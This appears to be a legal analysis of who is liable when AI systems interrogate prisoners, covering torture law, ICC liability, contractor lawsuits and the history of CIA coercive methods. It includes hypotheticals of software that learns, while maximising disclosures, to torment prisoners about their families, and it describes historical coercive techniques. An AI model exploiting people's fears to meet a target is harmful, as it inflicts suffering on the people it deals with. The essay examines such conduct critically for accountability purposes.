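The Convention against Torture also gives states duties that they can breach without torturing anyone. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that states must train interrogators about the ban and systematically review interrogation rules, methods and practices. They must investigate promptly and impartially wherever there is reasonable ground to believe that torture has occurred, and give victims a remedy and compensation. Article 16 extends the duties of training, review and investigation to lesser ill-treatment,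 so a state cannot delay an inquiry by arguing that the treatment was not severe enough to be torture.

The duty of review is harder to meet for software than for a manual for human interrogators, whose text an army can expect to stay the same after approval. An adaptive system may behave differently after an update or with a prisoner unlike those in the tests. A single approval before deployment would therefore not amount to systematic review, and someone has to keep reading the system's exchanges with prisoners.

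The duty to investigate applies even without a complaint. A transcript in which a man begs the machine to stop talking about his daughter, and it continues, could by itself be reasonable ground for an investigation. The duty also applies when there is no suspect. Investigators may find that severe suffering occurred but that nobody intended it. There would then be no torturer to prosecute, but the state must still take effective measures to prevent it from happening again.

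### The forms of criminal liability

The International Criminal Court (ICC), set up by the Rome Statute of 1998, can try only natural persons, so it cannot try a company or a program. The Convention against Torture works through national courts. It requires states to criminalise torture, attempted torture, and complicity or participation in torture. It also rules out superior orders as a defence, and a guard who followed a program's recommendation would have an even weaker excuse.

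Coercing a prisoner of war is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, so a prosecutor would have to charge torture, inhuman treatment, wilfully causing great suffering, or an outrage upon personal dignity.

For those more serious crimes, a person can be liable in several ways, each with its own mental element.

| Form of liability | Example | Mental element under the Rome Statute | Test at the Yugoslavia tribunal |
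|---|---|---|---|
| Committing the crime | An operator runs the sessions | Means to cause the suffering, or knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events | Intention, sometimes including knowing acceptance of a likely result |
| Ordering it | An officer tells the operator to use the system | Means the crime to occur, or knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events | Awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow |
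| Assisting it | An engineer supplies the system | Acts for the purpose of facilitating the crime | Knowledge that the help assists the crime |
| Superior responsibility | A commander fails to stop or report subordinates | Knew or should have known; for a civilian superior, knew or consciously disregarded clear information | Knew or had reason to know |

In *Lubanga* (2014), the ICC's appeals judges took "in the ordinary course of events" to mean virtual certainty. An officer who knew only that the software might cause severe suffering would not meet that test. If he knew that a crime was substantially likely, he might still meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's test for ordering a crime, which McAllister takes from the tribunal's appeal judgment in *Blaškić*.

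However, the accused need not have judged the suffering severe. Under the ICC's Elements of Crimes, he must have known the facts, and the court decides whether they amount to severe suffering. An operator who knew that a prisoner had stopped eating and was talking about suicide could not defend himself by saying he thought this was normal.

The ICC prosecutor's office has said that it will apply these rules to digital conduct. Its December 2025 policy treats the Rome Statute as technology-neutral, according to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*. The earlier *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (ICC Office of the Prosecutor, 2025) already said that people can commit war crimes against those in enemy hands by cyber means. The draft also covered crimes that technology merely "facilitates", which the digital rights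 group EFF explains as help through ordering, inducing, aiding or abetting. This could include the work of a firm's engineers. The final policy, quoted in GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*, says the office is ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators".

### Whether users can deny intending the harm

In the 2025 article that UNDEF reposted, McAllister predicts that without binding rules on military AI, "bad actors will deny any such torture was 'intentional'". They surely will, but a denial is credible only if it fits the evidence.

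Captors may deny intent by arguing that they wanted information, not suffering. American legal memoranda after 2001 contained roughly this argument. But the Convention against Torture's definition requires a purpose such as obtaining information, so anyone who makes the argument admits to that element. Under the Rome Statute, a captor also intends suffering if he knows that it will certainly follow, even if he does not want it. The argument would be stronger in an American court, because the US torture statute requires that the accused "specifically intended" severe pain or suffering.

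An officer who sets a system to frighten a prisoner intends the fear, even if the software chose the words and he could never have written them himself. A person can intend a result while leaving the steps to a machine. To show how hard it is to place intention when a machine acts, McAllister quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Dennett thought that Deep Blue, rather than its designers, had beaten Kasparov, since none of them found the winning moves. The designers still plainly intended the computer to win.

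The comparison also has a limit that helps the defence. Deep Blue's designers intended it to win, but they did not intend any particular sacrifice. If developers intended only that prisoners should talk, and the software found that distress made them talk, the distress resembles the sacrifice. The developers would then be guilty only if they knew about the distress.

An operator can gain knowledge from warning signs. He may honestly be surprised when a prisoner breaks down in the second week. If he reads the transcript, sees the prisoner and restarts the same system the next morning, he can no longer claim surprise at the result. By the fifth such restart, a court could reasonably find that he knew what would happen. Perez-Sales would have assessors consider design choices, repeated patterns and "tolerance of known effects" when deciding whether suffering was intentional. All of these are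 good evidence, but tolerating a known effect is much closer to the ICC's standard than tolerating a known risk.

Some older cases accepted risk-taking as sufficient for the mental element. McAllister describes one from occupied Germany, in which Nazi assault troopers had led a socialist senator and a Jewish resident through a small town behind a pig cart in 1933, with demeaning signs around their necks. The supreme court of the British zone reasoned that three of the accused, all old party officials, must at least have considered it possible that they were joining in "a system of violence and injustice", and it required nothing more. A national court that followed this approach could convict someone whom the ICC would acquit.

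McAllister's concern that people will blame a "rogue" machine has some support. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. If judges or military investigators think the same way, they may stop looking for a responsible person too early, although the law gives them no reason to stop.

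The strength of the denial depends on the facts. In each version of the case below, setting C runs for six weeks, the prisoner stops sleeping and eventually tries to kill himself, and a court accepts that his suffering was severe.

### A system built to exploit fear

If an army's specification called for software that finds what a prisoner fears most and returns to it until he talks, the officers who approved the specification and ordered the software's use could be guilty of ordering torture. An operator who understood the design and ran the sessions could be guilty of committing torture, because the software is only the operator's instrument. The state is also responsible for any such torture.

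The prosecution would have to prove that these people knew the method would cause severe suffering, not just discomfort. The specification alone may not show this, since the people who wrote it could say they expected a homesick prisoner to become more talkative. Test results would be better evidence, especially if the developers had scored how upset the role-players became and kept the versions that upset them most.

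The engineers at a private firm are harder to convict before the ICC. The Rome Statute requires that they helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer can say that his purpose was to fulfil a contract. A court might infer the criminal purpose if the feature had no other plausible use. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, it would be enough that the engineer knew what the army would do with the system.

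The ICC Office of the Prosecutor explains that a war crime must be associated with an armed conflict, and that the accused must also know the facts that establish the conflict's existence. An engineer who designed the system for a police force and left the firm years before the war is therefore unlikely to be a war criminal. He could still be complicit, under national law, in the torture of a criminal suspect.

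Software teams divide their work, and McAllister quotes the observation that no programmer on a large project knows the entire program. This may protect the person who wrote the speech recognition module from responsibility, but it does not protect the manager who read the specification and assigned the tasks.

### A system that learned to exploit fear

Suppose developers train an interrogation system to obtain as many disclosures as possible, and without anyone telling it to frighten prisoners, it learns to mention their families because they then disclose more. The state breaches Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention as soon as the system starts making painful remarks to prisoners who stay silent, but possibly no individual has committed a crime.

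The developers were careless, perhaps badly so. Anyone who trains software to maximise a score should know that it may find an unwelcome way to do so. But that general knowledge falls short of knowing that this system would almost certainly torment prisoners, so the ICC could not convict them on that basis. A national court with a lower standard might convict them if they had seen the behaviour in tests and shipped the system anyway.

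Legal responsibility changes once people learn that the sessions are causing suffering. A guard may report that the prisoner weeps after each session, or a medic may ask why he no longer sleeps. An operator who understands the cause commits a crime by continuing sessions that he knows will produce the same suffering. A developer who receives the transcripts and keeps the harmful behaviour in the next update because the disclosure figures have improved is in nearly the same legal position as one who designed it deliberately.

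Prosecutors would thus need to establish when each person knew. Office records are more useful for this than an analysis of the model, because they can show who opened which transcript, who attended the meeting about the medic's report, and who approved the update.

### A commander who read the logs

Suppose the camp commander read the weekly logs and let the sessions continue. If an operator below him knowingly committed torture, this is a standard case of superior responsibility, because the commander had effective control over the operator, knew of the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to stop it. He also had a duty to punish the operator or refer him for investigation. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) warns that commanders often lack technical expertise, but a commander doesn't need it to understand a transcript of a man pleading about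 his daughter.

Superior responsibility is harder to apply if no human subordinate had the necessary knowledge, perhaps because the system ran by itself and a technician only kept the servers working. McAllister thinks it would not be unreasonable to count robots among a commander's "forces" where they replace soldiers. Spadaro disagrees, arguing that superior responsibility concerns a relationship between people, and that the signs of effective control in ICC case law, such as the power to promote or discipline, make sense only for humans. A commander can switch off a machine but cannot punish it or send it for trial. She adds that the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, which a machine cannot do.

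Spadaro discusses the opposing view of Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who think the machine need only perform the outward act of the crime for a superior to be liable. They rely on cases where a superior remains liable even though his subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. She replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty intention.

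Her point about punishment is not decisive, because in the ICC judgment she relies on, effective control means the ability to prevent *or* repress crimes, and a commander can prevent them by shutting the system down. Her point about the missing crime is much stronger. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors responsible for crimes that their forces commit, so if no one below the commander has committed a crime, he cannot be responsible as a superior.

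If a commander read the logs, a prosecutor could still charge him with committing the crime himself, because he controls the sessions and knows their effects. The case is strongest if he approves the schedule every week. If he does nothing, the prosecutor must argue that failing to perform a legal duty can count as committing a crime, which the Rome Statute does not clearly settle. The duty itself is clear, because the Third Geneva Convention makes the officer in charge of a camp responsible for applying it there.

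A commander who never read the interrogation logs may be harder to convict than one who did. Proof that he should have known of a crime is enough for superior responsibility, but not for convicting him of committing the crime himself. Superior responsibility also requires a guilty subordinate. If the operator was guilty, the commander can be convicted because he should have known from the logs. If no one else knew either, the ICC probably cannot convict him of anything, though a military court might still punish him for neglecting his duty.

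Putting a human in charge of the machine does not guarantee that it won't abuse detainees. In the article UNDEF reposted, Bradley Moss, a lawyer for whistleblowers, wants an observer who can walk into the room and stop the process. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, replies that an overseer is fine "unless the human also believes that verbal torture is a good thing". Even then, an overseer who was present would be easier to prosecute than one who was absent.

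### An outsider who altered the system

Finally, suppose the army installed a harmless version resembling setting A, and someone broke in and changed it to exploit fear. The intruder may have committed several crimes under national law, including computer intrusion. Whether he also committed torture depends partly on whom he worked for. The Convention against Torture would not cover him if he acted alone and no official had instigated or tolerated the change.

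A hacker who altered an AI interrogation system could be guilty of a war crime if he knew it was questioning prisoners in a war and that severe suffering would follow. His act must also be connected with the conflict. Digital Watch notes that ordinary hacking falls outside the ICC's jurisdiction unless it forms part of, or facilitates, a crime under the Rome Statute. Someone who altered thousands of systems at random, including one in a prison camp, would probably lack the required connection with the conflict. If the hacker was a foreign intelligence officer, his conduct counts as that of his own state.

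The state holding the prisoner would not normally be responsible for the intruder's conduct, but Article 13 still requires it to protect prisoners from intimidation at all times. An army that left the system on an open network with a default password has failed in that duty. One that took good precautions has a much better defence, at least until it could have noticed the change. After that, it must end the sessions and get the prisoner medical help. If officers notice the change and keep the altered version because it works, they are in the same position as the operator who discovered what his own system had learned.

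If an army technician makes the same change against orders, however, the state is responsible for his conduct because he used his official position to do it. Investigators would therefore have to establish who changed the system and when, which they cannot do unless the army kept a record of every version.

### Whether a real gap remains

Most of the writing on this question concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof concludes that nobody can be directly liable for a violation if nobody intended it or acted recklessly. Spadaro quotes Crootof's view that it would be unjust to convict commanders for actions of a weapon that "they can neither predict nor punish". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks this accountability gap is overstated, and compares a weapon's mistakes with those of human soldiers. *Countering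 the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to him and defends the concern that accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when no human had intent or knowledge.

Heller's comparison is much less reassuring for interrogation than for targeting. Soldiers shoot the wrong people by mistake in every war, and the law does not treat each mistake as a crime. But a human interrogator who torments a man about his daughter for six weeks knows what he is doing and could be prosecuted for it. If software that learned the same method replaces him, the same treatment can occur without anyone having a guilty mind. The responsibility gap then includes conduct that would have been a crime if a person had done it, as well as accidents that would have gone unpunished anyway. This is the best argument for new rules, and it does not depend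 on whether machines can think.

The ICC prosecutor's office has not resolved how to handle crimes for which AI leaves no human responsible. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, the office's draft policy said only that cases in which AI results in crimes should follow the same principles as any other case, including the requirement of a guilty mind. Carpenter, a commentator, objected that this does not deal with cases where AI leaves a vacuum of human responsibility. The American Society of International Law reports that the final policy recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility.

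But interrogation gives people far more time to notice harm than a missile strike, which is over in seconds. Psychological suffering usually takes days or weeks to become severe, and during that time guards are nearby and the software records every word. Somebody will normally know before the suffering becomes severe, unless the captors have arranged not to know, so the period in which everyone is innocent should be short. The remaining gaps in liability are the careless developer and the commander who should have looked but had no guilty subordinate. States could close both by making it an offence to run such a system on prisoners without monitoring it, which would not require redefining torture.

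In most cases the larger obstacles would be proof and willingness to prosecute. The army that ran the system also holds the logs and may delete or classify them. Even with good evidence, commanders are difficult to convict. In 2016 the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba became the first person the ICC convicted for superior responsibility, but he was acquitted on appeal two years later. According to Digital Watch, there was no known public ICC case focused on cyber-enabled crimes when the policy appeared.

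Prosecutors have also declined to pursue well-documented cases in which humans conducted the interrogations and there was no ambiguity about a machine's intention. In 2012, the US Justice Department closed its last investigations into deaths in CIA custody without charging anyone. In 2020, ICC judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged torture by American forces and the CIA, but the prosecutor announced the next year that he would prioritise crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State.

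Prosecution is possible when a state wants it. In January 2022, a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, who had headed interrogations at a Damascus prison, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity that included torture. The prosecutors needed him to be in Germany and needed survivors who could testify. A prisoner questioned by software could also testify, but he might not know the name of anyone who ran it. He may find it easier to identify the company that supplied the software, and a civil suit against that company would not always require proof that anyone intended his suffering.

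## Lawsuits against companies that supply interrogation

Governments are largely immune from damages claims over their conduct in war, so former detainees tend to sue the contractors. A prisoner can bring a civil suit without persuading a prosecutor to act, and usually has to show only that his account is more likely than not to be true. American courts can also order a company to hand over its records, which for an automated interrogator would include the specification, the test results and the logs.

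The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 US law, lets federal courts hear foreigners' civil claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". From 1980, torture victims used it to sue individuals and later companies, until the Supreme Court ended nearly all such suits in June 2026.

### Al Shimari v. CACI

In 2003 the US military did not have enough interrogators for Abu Ghraib, a prison it ran near Baghdad, so the government hired some from CACI, a Virginia company. In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (Fourth Circuit, March 2026), the federal appeals court for Virginia described what happened. CACI had doubts about the qualifications of many of its recruits. The recruits formally answered to the army, but the army did not supervise them adequately, and they told military police how to treat detainees. Reports of abuse reached CACI's headquarters in October 2003, and the company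 did nothing to stop the abuse.

Three Iraqi detainees, Suhail Al Shimari, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and Salah Al-Ejaili, sued CACI in 2008. The abuse they suffered included sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks and threats with dogs, stress positions, and threats to their families. They argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, but did not claim that the interrogators had physically abused them. Conspirators are liable for what their partners do under the agreement, so CACI could be liable for abuse that soldiers carried out.

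Setting D has a similar division of labour, where the software recommends isolation and the guards impose it. Software cannot enter into an agreement, so a claimant would have to prove one between people at the company and people in the army, perhaps from emails about the purpose of the recommendations.

CACI (2025) raised most of the defences open to a military contractor. It claimed derivative immunity, under which a contractor shares the government's immunity for work the government validly authorised. It argued the case raised a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress, such as how to run a war. It also said its interrogators were "borrowed servants", for whom the army was responsible because the army controlled them.

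The first jury, in April 2024, asked repeatedly about the borrowed-servant defence and could not agree on a verdict. A second jury found CACI liable in November 2024 for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the three men, calls this the only suit by victims of American torture after September 2001 to reach trial (*Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026).

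In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind*, an article for government contractors, concluded from the ruling that derivative immunity is not automatic and that contractors must prove the government specifically authorised their actions. In June the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute. In August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, without finding that the jury had been wrong about the facts.

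The three men asked the Supreme Court on 30 November 2026 to restore the verdict. They argue that their case fits an exception left open by *Cisco*, which did not disturb claims for three offences recognised in the eighteenth century: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that in the appeals court they had compared CACI to pirates because it sought profit, was cruel, and acted without a sovereign's authority in a place no foreign sovereign controlled. One appeals judge replied that piracy is robbery at sea and that the men had never pleaded it. The Supreme Court will probably agree with him, because accepting the comparison would allow most torture claims again.

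The appeals court withdrew its March opinion, so that opinion's rulings on CACI's defences are no longer binding. A 2016 ruling in the same case is still useful to claimants. The court held in that ruling that judges can review a contractor's acts that were unlawful when committed, even if the military was in control.

### Salim v. Mitchell

Unlike CACI, which supplied interrogators, the psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen designed the CIA's interrogation programme. Two former CIA prisoners, Suleiman Abdullah Salim and Mohamed Ben Soud, sued the two psychologists in 2015 under the Alien Tort Statute, together with the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in a CIA prison in 2002. They alleged torture, war crimes and experimentation on people without their consent. Their lawsuit is the closest precedent for a developer who designs an interrogation system that others run.

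Earlier suits over the CIA's programme had failed before anyone heard evidence. In 2010 an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a claim that Jeppesen Dataplan had planned flights taking prisoners to be tortured, because the majority thought a trial would risk exposing state secrets. By 2015 a Senate committee had published a long summary of what the CIA had done, and the government did not try to block the case against the psychologists.

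The trial judge, Justin Quackenbush, refused in 2016 to dismiss the case as a political question or on grounds of immunity. In January 2017 he rejected an argument based on a 2006 statute that bars certain suits by foreigners whom the United States has detained as enemy combatants. In August he ruled that the claims should go to a jury.

Both sides had argued about a 1946 case in which a British military court tried three men from a Hamburg firm that supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The court convicted the firm's owner and his deputy, who knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. The psychologists' lawyers compared their clients to the technician. The comparison was poor because the psychologists had designed the programme, though it might suit a junior programmer.

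The parties settled on 17 August 2017, less than three weeks before the trial was due to start, and kept the terms secret. In a joint statement, the psychologists acknowledged that they had worked with the CIA on a programme that contemplated specific coercive methods, but denied responsibility for what had happened to the three men. The CIA had agreed to indemnify the psychologists' company against legal liability, which weakens the deterrent effect of a lawsuit because the public may pay instead of the company.

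The case shows that a designer of interrogations can come within weeks of a jury trial even if others carried out most of the abuse. But the settlement set no precedent, and the same claimants could not bring the same suit after *Cisco*.

### Cisco v. Doe

Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of network equipment, is the most like a software supplier of these defendants. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued it in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had designed and built much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture them. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

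Justice Sotomayor described the allegations in her U.S. Supreme Court dissent. Cisco allegedly promised in its marketing to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong. The system was meant to collect practitioners' addresses, internet histories, and financial and family information. Officials then allegedly used information about some detainees' relatives, and threats against those relatives, to make the detainees renounce their beliefs. This alleged conduct resembles setting C, except that people did the questioning and also used explicit threats and physical torture.

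In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, revived the claims against the company. *Current Cases*, from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Human Rights Law Foundation, quotes the court's finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged "essential technical assistance", given with awareness that torture and other abuses were substantially likely. On that reasoning, a firm that customised an interrogation system for a government it knew to be abusive would have faced a serious risk of liability.

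The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 23 June 2026. By six votes to three, it held that only Congress can create new grounds for suing over violations of international law, partly because such suits affect foreign policy. The Court reasoned that if the Alien Tort Statute does not allow suits over torture itself, it does not allow suits against companies for assisting torture either.

The Court also rejected, by eight votes to one, a claim against two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Act allows a suit against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority read this as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, so helping the torturer is not enough. Sotomayor disagreed, and one of her examples was an informant who passes on sensitive information so that someone else can "tailor the torture to the victim's weaknesses".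 A vulnerability profile serves the same purpose, but no other justice joined that part of her opinion.

The ruling was about who may sue and where, not whether Cisco's alleged conduct was lawful. In the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law prohibits the abuses and recognises liability for aiding them.

The plaintiffs are now trying to continue with state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and both sides filed briefs on this in September 2026. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the Alien Tort Statute still lets federal courts hear such claims because it covers "any civil action by an alien for a tort" that violates international law. Cisco replies that this would bring back by another route what the Supreme Court had just rejected. The plaintiffs have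 the better reading of the text. The blog's author agrees with them, but had joined a brief on their side. If the plaintiffs lose, they may have to start again in a state court.

### The claims that remain

The Torture Victim Protection Act would be of little use to a prisoner questioned by software. It covers only torture under the authority of a foreign nation, so it would not normally help a prisoner of the US Army. It allows suits only against individuals, not companies. The victim must have been in the offender's custody or physical control, and an engineer in California could easily deny having either. The Act also uses the narrow American definition of mental torture, which requires prolonged harm.

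A contractor's employee who ran the sessions in the camp would be more exposed to liability. *Cisco* protects people who help a torturer, but an operator who starts the software each morning and watches the prisoner break down arguably subjects the prisoner to torture directly.

State law is more promising for claims against companies, partly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), decided two months before *Cisco*. A Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and an injured soldier sued the company for negligence. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains that the Court discarded a rule that in effect shielded contractors from state-law claims over their conduct in war zones. Federal law no longer blocks such a claim if the government neither required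 nor authorised the conduct. The men in *Al Shimari* could not benefit from the ruling because they had dropped their state-law claims years earlier.

Under *Hencely*, a company whose interrogation software learned to exploit fear without anyone asking for it cannot easily argue that the army authorised this. A company that built the software to exploit fear, exactly as the army ordered, has a better defence, although its conduct was worse. Courts could limit this problem by holding that an army cannot validly authorise torture, but the defence might still work for milder pressure whose legality is uncertain.

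Manufacturers of military equipment have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer told the government about any dangers it knew of and the government did not. An instruction to obtain as many disclosures as possible is hardly a precise specification of what the software may say to a prisoner. A company that hid bad test results would also lose this protection.

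Other countries' courts may be more receptive. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada let Eritrean workers pursue claims that a Canadian mining company had violated customary international law through forced labour. That case also settled before trial.

### What a claimant would have to prove

Suppose the prisoner in setting C goes home after the war and sues the American company that made the software. Assault and battery, two of the claims in the *Cisco* litigation, would not apply, because battery requires physical contact, assault requires fear of imminent contact, and the software neither touched him nor threatened to. A better claim would be intentional infliction of emotional distress. In most American states, he would have to show that the company intentionally or recklessly caused him severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Recklessness is easier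 to prove than the near-certain knowledge that the International Criminal Court requires.

He would also have to show that the software caused his distress. The company would blame combat, captivity and worry about his family, which would have upset him anyway. He could rebut much of this if dated logs showed that he slept normally until the software started mentioning his daughter and stopped sleeping soon afterwards. But the government could claim that the logs are state secrets, even if the company has its own copy.

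Proving fault depends heavily on what the company sold. A firm that built its product to question detainees knows that the people questioned will be captive and that the army wants them to talk. If its sales material promised to identify each prisoner's "pressure points", a jury would need little else to find that the firm had foreseen the distress. Cisco's alleged promise to tailor its system supported the claim of fault in the same way in the Falun Gong case. But a purpose-built product can be blameless, as in setting A, so the claimant must identify the feature that hurt him.

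The maker of a general-purpose language model that is open to the public has a much stronger defense if an army rents the model and writes the instructions itself. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by running services that they knew Islamic State used. A victim's family had to show that the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute, but a court would probably reason similarly about a publicly available AI model.

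Zyklon B was also a general-purpose product, sold widely as a pesticide. The firm's owner was guilty because he knew what one customer was doing with it. An AI company could acquire similar knowledge if its engineers adjusted the model for the army, or if its misuse team read transcripts of a prisoner begging the machine to stop. Unlike the seller of a canister, the company could then cut off the army's access. If it renewed the contract instead, it could no longer cite the product's many innocent uses as a defence.

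If AI companies were liable only for what they actually knew, they would have a reason not to read the transcripts. Negligence law reduces that incentive because it holds companies to what a reasonable company would have found out, but many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm. The army will often get its interrogator from a smaller firm that built it on another company's model. That firm chose the measure of success and tested the result, so the prisoner would usually do best to sue it first, if it has the money or insurance to pay him.

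## What psychologists did in American interrogations after 2001

Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed the CIA's interrogation programme and later settled a lawsuit over it before trial. Other psychologists advised military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, and the American Psychological Association, the profession's main body in the United States, adopted ethics rules that let them continue. Many of the ideas the psychologists used were already in a 1963 CIA manual.

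### The KUBARK manual

The CIA's *KUBARK Counterintelligence Interrogation* (1963) is a guide to questioning suspected spies who resist. KUBARK was the agency's code name for itself. The CIA released the fullest official text so far in July 2026, five years after The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, asked for a new review. Most of the restored passages concern administration. One suggests how suspicious the agency was, citing estimates that up to 70% of Soviet defectors over several years after 1955 were controlled agents.

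"KUBARK Counterintelligence Interrogation", a 1963 CIA manual, sorts prisoners into nine personality types and suggests an approach to each. With an "orderly-obstinate" man, the interrogator should be friendly, keep the room neat and perhaps talk about the man's coin collection. With a greedy, demanding man, the interrogator should sound like an understanding father or big brother. Accusing a guilt-ridden man is risky, because he may confess to things he never did.

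The authors had little trust in these personality types. They wrote that all such types distort, and cited research that found interrogators' personality judgements largely unreliable. They used the types anyway because the agency lacked the time to study each prisoner in depth. Yet they held that coercion works far better when it matches the prisoner's personality, and that heavy pressure is a waste if "a tap on the psychological jugular" will do. They cited no study for this claim, which depends on the kind of judgement they had just called unreliable.

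In their account, coercion works through regression, in which an adult under enough stress loses his more mature defences and becomes childlike. The captors take away his clothes and may give him an oversized outfit without a belt, so that he has to hold up his trousers. They feed him and let him sleep at irregular times so that he can't settle into a routine. As he grows anxious, the interrogator becomes his only source of relief and starts to resemble a parent. The prisoner may then feel guilty about resisting, and when he wavers, the interrogator offers him a face-saving excuse to give in. The account takes its phrase for the prisoner's condition, "debility, dependency, and dread", from a study of American prisoners whom the Chinese had pressured. The account also warns that a prisoner kept in this state too long may sink into apathy and become harder to question.

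There was little scientific evidence behind this. In one experiment that the CIA cited, 17 paid volunteers lay in a respirator with their arms and legs in rigid cylinders and almost nothing to look at. Only six lasted the full 36 hours. Four stopped because of anxiety and panic, and seven because of physical discomfort. The CIA conceded that experiments of this kind had little application to interrogation, but suggested that a dark, soundproof cell could produce in hours or days the effects that an ordinary cell produced in weeks or months.

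Psychologists had objected that pressure damages a prisoner's memory as much as his will. The CIA replied that even a confused man knows whether he is a spy, and that interrogators would ease the pressure after he confessed so that he could supply accurate details. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether he works for the Soviet Union, but poor if the interrogators want details of a plot that may not exist, as they often did after 2001. It also doesn't account for a prisoner who knows he is not a spy but confesses to make the pressure stop.

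At least one person linked KUBARK to the later programme, though nobody has shown that the programme's designers worked from the manual. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA officer who became the agency's chief of interrogations in autumn 2002 had been involved in 1980s interrogation training in Latin America that drew on KUBARK. The CIA had earlier reprimanded him for his methods.

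### From resistance training to interrogation

A more direct source was SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), a training programme meant to protect American soldiers. The armed forces introduced it in response to the Korean War, when Chinese captors got American airmen to confess falsely to waging germ warfare. Instructors playing enemy captors hooded trainees, slapped them, kept them awake and shut them in small boxes. The Navy also waterboarded some of them.

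In December 2001 the CIA asked Mitchell, who had recently retired from the Air Force after working in SERE, to study an al-Qaeda manual on resisting interrogation. He wrote a paper on it with Jessen, who was still a SERE psychologist. Both men had helped teach Americans to withstand abuse, and they went on to propose using the same treatment to overcome prisoners' resistance. Truthout's *Guidebook to False Confessions* identifies one of the documents behind this reversal, a SERE instructors' manual that John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, used in drafting legal advice on torture.

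In July 2002 the Pentagon's lawyers asked the agency that oversaw SERE for a list of the program's techniques and their psychological effects. The agency supplied the list and warned that extreme duress could produce unreliable information.

The Justice Department then used the training's safety record as evidence that the techniques were harmless. Its August 2002 memorandum noted that only 0.14% of the 26,829 students who took the Air Force course between 1992 and 2001 had left for psychological reasons. This is very weak evidence about prisoners, because the students were healthy soldiers in a short exercise who knew that their captors were colleagues and would let them go. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), lawyers whom the American Psychological Association had hired to investigate its own conduct, made much the same objection in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines,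 National Security Interrogations, and Torture*.

In December 2002, military trainers at Guantánamo gave interrogators a class based on a chart from a 1957 study of how Chinese interrogators had extracted confessions, many of them false. The trainers removed the chart's title, which had described the methods as communist.

### Mitchell and Jessen

The CIA first used the method on Abu Zubaydah, whom it captured in Pakistan in March 2002 and mistook for one of al-Qaeda's most senior leaders. Before that, FBI agents had questioned him by building rapport, and he told them that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had planned the September 2001 attacks. Mitchell arrived in April. He and Jessen drew on "learned helplessness", a finding from experiments in which dogs that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape even when they could. They wanted the prisoner to believe that he had no control over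 what happened to him.

The CIA isolated Abu Zubaydah for 47 days. Interrogators, including Mitchell and Jessen, then waterboarded him at least 83 times in August 2002. Hoffman and colleagues recount that Mitchell later explained on television how he decided whether to pour water over a prisoner's face for 10, 20 or 40 seconds.

The interrogators also planned to exploit Abu Zubaydah's apparent fear of insects. The August memorandum noted this fear and approved a proposal to put a harmless insect into a cramped box with him. According to a later memorandum, the CIA never did so.

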